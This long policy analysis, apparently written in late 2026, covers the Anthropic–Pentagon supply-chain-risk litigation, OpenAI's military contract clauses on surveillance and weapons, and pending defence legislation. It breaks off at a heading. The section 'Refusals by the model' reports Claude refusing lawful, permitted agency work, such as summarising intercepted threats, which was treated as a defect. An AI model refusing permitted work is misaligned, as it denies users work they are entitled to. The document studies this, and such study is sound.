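| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
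| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Lin (2026) blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, but left the department free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered whether the exclusion was legal. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war (quoted in MeriTalk).

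Lin's August ruling depended partly on a four-page memorandum by Michael, which was the only analysis behind the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that a model does not change after delivery and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version is a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The department produced nothing to contradict this and dropped the claim about interference during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

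The remaining rationale was distrust of the company. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary and doesn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also asserted that no milder measure would work but had discussed none, although the statute requires a reasoned finding on that point. The department acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, which violated the company's Fifth Amendment right to due process.

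Lin's First Amendment finding was more damaging for the government. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the sanctions, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The department first mentioned a designation after the dispute became public, and the sanctions came the day after Amodei's statement. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of its critic. MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose a different AI supplier.

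The D.C. Circuit saw the case mainly as a contract dispute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved unclear points of the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even though Anthropic did it openly and, as Katsas put it, "with noble intentions".

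The majority could agree with Lin about section 3252 and still uphold the exclusion, because FASCSA refers to "any person" where the older statute refers to "an adversary". The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had taken action against the company, but found no causal link, because Hegseth had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term. Different evidence does not fully explain the disagreement, since Lin relied on Hegseth's post of 27 February as proof of retaliation, and Anthropic (2026) listed the same post among the documents under review in its brief to the D.C. Circuit.

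The D.C. Circuit and Lin also disagreed about urgency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of advance notice partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic got to respond afterwards, but the department kept the exclusion in place. Lin saw no emergency, because the department controlled which future models it installed and had continued negotiating with Anthropic.

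### Henderson's dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as the older statute and that the department had therefore used it unlawfully. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside FASCSA.

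The statute's list gives each reading some support. Henderson's is supported by the fact that courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and people extract data for many reasons, which favours Katsas. The problem with his reading is that every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is manipulation, the department could exclude almost any AI supplier once it reasonably judged that the refusals threatened national security. Congress may have wanted to give the department that much discretion, but the word "manipulate" is a weak basis for such a broad power.

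On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court grants few such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the importance of the issue for other contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

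### Refusals by the model

The government's evidence of unreliability included Claude's refusals to do official work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refused requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Steptoe mentions that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what may be the same episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Staff there were using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with them and its partners to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

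In these accounts, none of the refusals concerned mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The model was refusing work that Anthropic allowed. For example, an analyst might lawfully ask for a summary of an intercepted threat, and the model might decline because of the violent language. Anthropic had the same interest as its customer in fixing this defect. The two prohibitions, by contrast, existed only in the contract for Claude Gov.

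The D.C. Circuit treated both as evidence that Claude might fail when the military needed it. That is understandable from a commander's point of view, because the reason for a refusal makes no difference to an operation that depends on an answer. But the remedies differ. A buyer can specify how often a model may refuse lawful requests and measure the rate on a test set that resembles its real work. The Defense Department was already testing each version of Claude with prompts that imitated its intended uses, so it could have rejected a version that refused too often. Such tests are less useful for unforeseen tasks, which are common in war. A contractual prohibition can't be tested this way, so the buyer has to decide whether to accept it.

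The government's strongest remaining argument concerns retraining. Anthropic could not change a delivered model, but it would train the next one, and a buyer might fail to notice a subtle change in what the new model refuses to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority found this influence sufficient even after the government had abandoned its claim about tampering with deployed models. But every AI supplier has the same influence, so it cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

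### Who should decide

The government's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If the company thinks surveillance law is outdated, it can lobby Congress like anyone else. A contract that forbids lawful operations lets a private firm make defence policy, and a firm with worse values could use the same power to obstruct a legitimate war. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" after the armed forces rely on it.

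Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. He described this as giving the company an approval role in operations. The company may have meant the exceptions as flexibility, but an officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer a call. Even Lawfare's analysis, which considered the designation unlawful, accepted that some concerns about vendor reliability with Claude were real.

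Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something isn't the same as governing. It knew more than its customer about how Claude fails, and engineering firms are normally expected to speak up when they believe their product is unsafe for a particular job. The department could buy another model, and Hegseth said that several suppliers were willing. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

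The appeal to democracy is a strong reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and both Lin and Anthropic accepted that the department could refuse to. It is a much weaker reason to punish the company, because an elected government keeps full control of its policy when it buys elsewhere. The exclusion therefore needs some further reason. The department argued that Claude might still reach its systems inside another contractor's software, which is a real problem when developers sell through integrators. But Michael didn't mention this problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules for barring contractors also restrict subcontracting. A clause telling contractors to leave Claude out of a particular system would have been narrower still.

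### What the prohibitions gave non-citizens

The surveillance prohibition did not protect foreigners abroad. Suppose an intelligence agency collected the messages of everyone in a foreign city and told Claude to sort them for signs of political unrest. The prohibition would not have applied, because it covered only mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic's policy for government customers allowed the agency to analyse foreign intelligence. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei expressly supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

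It is less clear whether the prohibition would protect non-citizens inside the United States, because the court papers describe it in different ways. Anthropic's declaration refers to "mass surveillance of Americans", while Katsas wrote of "domestic surveillance". A Nigerian student in Ohio could fall under the second description but not the first. Amodei's emails also mention US persons, which would include permanent residents but not the student. If the parties had signed a contract, these people's protection would have depended on a definition that neither side seems to have argued about in public.

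Anthropic could defend limiting its surveillance prohibition to Americans. A government that watches its own population can use what it learns to intimidate opponents and stay in power. Amodei's January 2026 essay called for a hard line against such abuses inside democracies. States also routinely gather intelligence on foreigners, and a supplier that forbade this could hardly have worked for intelligence agencies.

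Yet one of his main reasons, that AI lets an agency combine and analyse far more information than legislators had imagined, applies at least as strongly to foreigners. Foreigners abroad had less protection under US law to begin with, so they have fewer safeguards left when analysis becomes easier. Anthropic's commercial usage policy reflects this better than its government one. On paper, a resident of Berlin has more protection against a private company using Claude than against an American intelligence agency, because the commercial policy restricts tracking people's location or communications without their consent and makes no exception for foreigners.

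The prohibition on fully autonomous weapons would have covered people of every nationality, and most of those at risk from an American weapon are foreigners. Anthropic justified it largely on grounds of reliability, which matters for civilians because a weapon that often misidentifies its targets will kill people who should have been safe. But if a later Claude could select targets as accurately as a trained soldier, someone who thinks a human should make every decision to kill would still object, while most of Anthropic's stated reason would disappear. Amodei left this possibility open when he said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

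The prohibition also left out decision-support software, as does most of the senior review under Directive 3000.09. It therefore did not cover the reported use of Claude to propose targets inside Maven during the campaign against Iran. So neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon was trying to stop the use of Claude most likely to affect foreign civilians that year.

Anthropic might not have noticed even a clear breach, because it could not read the department's prompts. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the company was also prepared to grant exceptions. Foreigners were relying on a promise the department had made to Anthropic, not to them. That promise depended on the department's honesty, and Anthropic might waive it over the phone.

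Claude's training could in principle give foreigners more protection than the two prohibitions do. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that sets out the values and conduct it aims to train into the model. The constitution directs Claude to weigh harm to people outside the conversation, without limiting this to Americans. It also directs Claude not to help any group seize or hold power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models, which are available to the general public, and it acknowledges that some models trained for specialised purposes do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialised model, and Anthropic has not published an equivalent document for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this concern for people outside the conversation remains in the version the military used.

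The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to keep values in a military model that could lead it to refuse a task. A contract clause protects only the people it names, but a model with such values might hesitate to help with an atrocity regardless of who the victims are. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse is a form of manipulation, and the department may exclude the supplier if it reasonably fears the consequences. The department would often have good reason to object, because such a model would also refuse some legitimate work, but the ruling does not require it to distinguish those refusals from refusals to help with an atrocity.

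### The price of refusing

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its agreement, which was capped at $200 million. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for work on a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures are Anthropic's own and include losses from the boycott that Lin struck down. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June, but Lin gave them little weight because she had already blocked most of the measures by then.

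The remaining exclusion covers work for the Defense Department, and its limits are unclear. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors that they may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products on government work, report that use, and stop if the department tells them to. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to enforce the ban broadly. Some officials have suggested that the ban also covers certain systems a company isn't using to perform a contract, which may go beyond what FASCSA allows.

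Meanwhile, parts of the government kept working with the company. In April Anthropic announced plans to offer its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed possible collaboration with Amodei. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use the model. A supplier whose product is hard to replace can evidently refuse a demand and keep some of its government customers, but few suppliers are in that position. A small company that earned most of its income from defence might not survive long enough to win in court.

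The rulings have conflicting implications for how other suppliers should refuse. If Lin is right about the motive, a company that kept its objections out of the press might have lost only the contract, but if Katsas is right, it would still have been excluded, because the refusal itself was the reason. Under either ruling, the cautious course is to settle restrictions before the armed forces depend on a product, and to word them so that nobody could mistake them for a right to approve operations. The department would most easily accept a restriction that only repeats existing law, but that would add little protection for foreigners. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department.

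## OpenAI's Pentagon contract: a surveillance limit for US persons

On 28 February 2026, the day after the Defense Department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI published part of its own contract with the department. OpenAI had accepted the wording that Anthropic refused, which lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The contract also limits surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects of Anthropic's two prohibitions, but mostly by repeating laws and policies that already bind the department. Two days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI published a stronger surveillance clause. It protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which leaves out most non-citizens.

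The public knows the wording mainly from excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The full contract may contain definitions or other terms that change what the excerpts mean.

### The February clauses

OpenAI announced three "red lines" for the department's use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract's restrictions are narrower than these red lines.

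The weapons clause bars the department from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It applies only where another rule already requires human control, and there may be few such cases. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launching a weapon. The clause might therefore not stop the department from using a model to direct an autonomous weapon, although the contract repeats the directive's testing requirements. The limit on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a human.

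OpenAI says the department can't loosen these limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Within days, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined whether a contract can do this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* The contract excerpts support OpenAI's claim only in part. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The surveillance laws are cited with years, but the years are part of their names, and lawyers normally use an act's name to mean its current version. A general clause elsewhere in the contract could fix every reference as of February 2026. Without one, the weapons limit could change when the department rewrites the directive, as President Trump ordered it to do in June.

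The clause on intelligence has three parts:

- When the department handles private information for intelligence purposes, it will comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Order 12333 and its own directives, which require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".
- It will not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".
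- It will not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. That act generally keeps the armed forces out of civilian policing.

The word "unconstrained" makes the second part weak, since a surveillance programme with any internal rules is arguably constrained. The listed laws have also allowed extensive surveillance. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one FISA provision. Laperruque works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity.

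### Data the government can buy

Critics in February focused on the words "private information", because the government can buy much of the information it wants about people. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history. *Chatrie v. United States* extended that reasoning to shorter periods in June 2026. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that federal agencies apply these rulings only when they compel a company to produce records. They buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. The Pentagon interprets mass domestic surveillance as excluding these purchases.

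The purchases can involve very large amounts of data. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

Language models make such data more useful to an analyst. Older software mostly joined datasets through a shared identifier such as a phone number. Just Security describes studies in which language models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's politics from text that did not mention politics. An analyst could therefore start with an opinion and ask a model for everyone who seems to hold it. The answers will sometimes be wrong, and Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated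 the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent.

Anthropic had asked the department to promise explicitly not to collect Americans' public information in bulk, including data from brokers, and the department refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*. OpenAI's February contract contained no such promise. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military could use public information only for authorised national security missions, with strict oversight. Those are the existing rules, which Anthropic considered inadequate.

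### The March amendment

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract and told employees that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had agreed on new wording by 2 March but had not signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

The amendment has two sentences. The first, which opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department confirms in the second that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

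The opening words could limit the prohibition or merely reinforce it. If they limit it, the department has promised only not to conduct surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks this reading is better because the rest of the published contract also defines its limits in terms of existing law.

The word "intentionally" could leave much of what worries critics outside the limit. When agencies collect information under Executive Order 12333, they generally treat any data about Americans as incidental, even if they know in advance that they will collect some. Tillipman warns that compliance could come to depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of what information about Americans it produces.

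The excerpts don't define "domestic surveillance" either. It could mean surveillance inside the United States or surveillance of Americans anywhere, so it's unclear whether the limit protects an American living in Paris. Laperruque also notes that the government has long maintained that "surveillance" covers only collecting data, not searching data it already has. The second sentence helps because it adds "tracking" and "monitoring" and refers to the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement, but the published text doesn't define those words.

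"U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents. "Nationals" adds very few people, because nearly all US nationals are citizens. The main exception is people born in American Samoa.

Despite these gaps, the amendment is a real improvement for Americans. It covers commercially acquired data, which the February text did not clearly cover and which the department had refused to put off limits for Anthropic.

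OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this exclusion. The company wrote that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman said it would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds easier to arrange. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful because of the NSA's powers and record. But he asks how it would apply to a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an intelligence agency could ask another part of the department to run a task for it.

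### One dataset, three people

Suppose a special operations command buys location records from a prayer app, as in the 2020 report, and asks an OpenAI model which users regularly visit the same few mosques. The users include an American citizen in Chicago, an Indonesian student on a visa in the same city, and a shopkeeper in Jakarta.

The contract protects the citizen most. If the command tracked her deliberately, it would breach the March clause, even though it bought the data legally. But the command might reply that it was looking for militants abroad and came across her incidentally. Laperruque calculates that if 1 per cent of the app's users were American, the records would cover nearly a million Americans, so this could happen to many people. If an analyst then looked her up by name, she could argue that the word "use" in the clause covers the search, and the government could answer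 that searching its own data isn't surveillance. OpenAI would find it hard to check whether the law allowed any of this, because the executive branch has never published why it thinks such purchases satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on the question.

The student is neither a US person nor a US national, so the March clause does not protect him. He still benefits from parts of the February text. The department promised to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which generally protects non-citizens who live in the country. The law enforcement clause makes no distinction by citizenship, so it could apply if the command were tracking him for the local police. Neither provision clearly covers purchased data in a foreign intelligence project. The consequences could also be worse for him than for the citizen, because the government may use some foreign intelligence to vet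 immigrants, and he could lose his visa because of a model's mistaken inference. If he became a permanent resident, the March clause would cover him, although the data and the risk of a mistake would be the same.

The shopkeeper has very little protection. The command needs a foreign intelligence purpose, but Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence to include information about the activities of foreign persons, so almost any official interest in him could qualify. The contract does not name Biden's Order 14086, which has safeguards for foreigners. That order binds the agencies anyway, but it concerns signals intelligence and may not cover data from a broker.

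The exclusion of intelligence agencies probably protects people like the shopkeeper more than any clause OpenAI quoted, since the NSA intercepts foreigners' communications on a very large scale. It does not help him in this example unless the command counts as an intelligence agency, and OpenAI and the department could end the exclusion without consulting anyone abroad. The weapons clause applies regardless of nationality, but it would not help him if an officer approved a strike on the model's advice, because the model would be supporting a decision rather than operating as an autonomous weapon.

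### Late remedies and OpenAI's safeguards

Laperruque was puzzled that the department accepted from OpenAI what it had just refused from Anthropic. Tillipman attributes the different outcomes to who would interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the department interprets, so the department gave up little and did not have to fear that a supplier would cut it off during an operation. Altman similarly wrote that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did".

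In the prayer app example, the command would decide for itself that its search was lawful and run it. OpenAI could dispute that decision or, as the company points out, terminate the contract over a breach. Tillipman objects that either remedy would come too late, because the command would already have its list of worshippers. OpenAI has not disclosed what type of agreement it signed, so outsiders can't tell which disputes process applies. When asked whether he was worried about a future dispute over what is legal, Altman answered "Yes, I am" and added that OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to.

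OpenAI's main reply is that it does not rely on the contract alone. It runs the models in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It controls its own technical safeguards, including classifiers that it can update and use to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the project. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's. Lin later found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov or block a prompt, which supports the comparison. Tillipman agrees that OpenAI's safeguards may be the most meaningful protection in the deal.

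It is harder to judge how many forbidden uses they would stop. Cloud deployment keeps the model off the weapon itself, but the model could still suggest targets, and a weapon with a data link could perhaps take instructions from a remote server. OpenAI is confident that the department cannot use the cloud version to power a fully autonomous weapon, but whether that is true depends on how the weapon communicates.

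The surveillance limit is difficult to enforce because it depends on legal status. A classifier cannot reliably tell from a table of phone locations which phones belong to US persons. A safeguard that detected any attempt to track a large population would be simpler and would also protect people who are not US persons, but it would block foreign intelligence work that the contract permits.

OpenAI also has limited freedom to use its safeguards against the department's wishes. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped excellent models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", but that leverage would weaken if a competitor caught up. NSPM-11's rules against disabling or modifying systems and the government's victory over Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit have since made refusals riskier for every supplier.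 OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on what its classifiers have blocked.

### The people outside the argument

In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026) objects that the dispute left out people outside the United States. Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, notes that even Anthropic opposed only domestic surveillance. She warned in 2009 that American law allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications and that its agencies were presumably doing so. Edward Snowden's disclosures confirmed this in 2013. She expects AI to make such surveillance possible on a much larger scale.

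Irion doubts that contracts can solve the problem. She thinks only restrictions built into the models would reliably deter misuse, and that these would be bad for business. She argues that if other governments negotiated their own deals with AI companies, they would reproduce the American division between insiders and outsiders. She wants binding international rules on privacy in the use of AI, and suggests that the EU insist on the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have.

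She overstates the case when she writes that no national rules restrain the US military here. Executive Order 14086 imposes limits, and she acknowledges that it is still in force, though she doubts how much protection it offers under the current administration.

The counterargument is that foreign intelligence is a legitimate function of any state. Governments need to know whether another army is preparing to attack, whether a rival is keeping to an arms agreement and where hostages are. International law has no general ban on espionage, and most of Irion's potential allies in Europe spy too. A supplier that prohibited all surveillance of foreigners would refuse work that voters in most democracies expect their governments to do.

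American foreign intelligence agencies must also follow rules such as Executive Order 14086, which prohibits them from collecting signals intelligence to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity or religion.

This is a good argument against a complete ban, but it does not justify leaving foreigners out of the contract altogether. OpenAI could have asked the department to promise, for people of every nationality, not to use the models for the purposes Order 14086 already prohibits. The department could hardly have called this an obstacle to lawful operations, and the promise could have remained in force even if a president later revoked the order. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have proposed it.

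### The May agreements

OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

That phrase could describe either contracts with no supplier restrictions or contracts like OpenAI's, which permit all lawful purposes but add limits. The announcement left unclear whether the other companies received the March surveillance clause and whether OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies still applies.

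Google made promises about weapons and surveillance after leaving Project Maven and withdrew them in 2025. It has not published its contract with the department, so outsiders cannot check whether the contract keeps any part of either promise.

The department says it needs no further restriction because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security reports that companies other than Anthropic have mostly gone along with this. The department also has many suppliers, which weakens any limit that only some of them secured. If one company's terms forbid a task, the department can use another company's model.

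### The 2027 defence authorization bill

Congress could set limits that apply whichever supplier the department uses, most likely in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate draft borrows heavily from a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The senators presented their bill as a response to the department's attempts to blacklist AI companies over their safeguards (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

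The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of the Coons-Reed text. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's version would:

- require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force";
- require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected targets;
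- require systems to comply with international law, including the law of armed conflict;
- put the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into statute and set criteria for testing;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would protect people of every nationality from unreliable weapons. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them if they were in a statute, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. However, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Senate text does not directly address the waiver for urgent military need in Directive 3000.09, which leaves it unclear whether that waiver would survive.

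The original Coons-Reed bill may also have treated some human oversight as temporary. A memorandum quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) describes a requirement for oversight and manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Like Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, this requirement depends on reliability, so the protection could end as models improve. It is unclear whether the committee kept this condition.

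Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. If that summary is accurate, the ban would protect anyone in the country, including visa holders, whom OpenAI's clause leaves out. It presumably has exceptions, since without them the military could not use AI to find a foreign spy on an American base. Liang finds the committee's surveillance protections less specific than those in competing Democratic bills.

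| Would the surveillance limit cover this person? | Anthropic's prohibition | OpenAI's March clause | Senate bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at home | Yes, against mass surveillance | Yes, against deliberate surveillance | Yes |
| Visa holder in the United States | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Foreigner abroad | No | No | No |

The Senate bill also requires a report on how the department is carrying out its civilian harm instruction, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The report would give Congress some information about a programme that mainly protects foreigners and that the department was reportedly winding down in 2025.

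The House bill leaves much more to the department. Its committee version gave the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and stop the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also contained a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly, as its *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* shows.

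In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not take it up, and similar bills are still pending.

On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its version of the defence bill, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), under a procedure that attached an unrelated and contentious bill on voter eligibility. On average, Congress has finished the annual bill 45 days into the fiscal year, which in 2026 would have been mid-November.

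Members of both chambers are now negotiating a final text, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expects Congress to settle it alongside defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The negotiators could keep the Senate's AI rules, adopt the looser House version or drop both.

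## The "unbiased AI" clause: values the US government does write into contracts

The Defense Department would not let Anthropic's values limit its use of Claude, but it writes its own values into AI contracts. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", and a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The principles govern a model's answers but don't restrict how officials use them, so they were much easier for the government to adopt than a limit on surveillance, which would have restricted the government itself.

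### From an executive order to contract templates

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), defines the two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
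- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Trump's main example was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in the images it produced. His broad definition of DEI covers discrimination by race or sex, the suppression of facts about either, and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

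The order binds agencies. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, turned it into duties for suppliers in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), required agencies to put the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies also had to add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending one, and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

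Agencies moved at different speeds. The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions in May, in its *Acquisition Letter* (2026). The Defense Department's guidance is dated 20 October, more than seven months after Vought's deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that it came from John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, and contains three templates. Officials who need a model use the first to choose which documents to demand. The second has wording for the solicitation, and the third for the contract.

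The department's older tenets on responsible AI carry less authority than Tenaglia's guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review, as saying that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction". Four of the ten project officials in her survey said the requirements for their systems were not aligned with the tenets. Tenaglia's guidance is also a memorandum, but it carries out a presidential order, states that compliance is mandatory and gives officials text to paste into contracts.

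### From a disputed answer to termination

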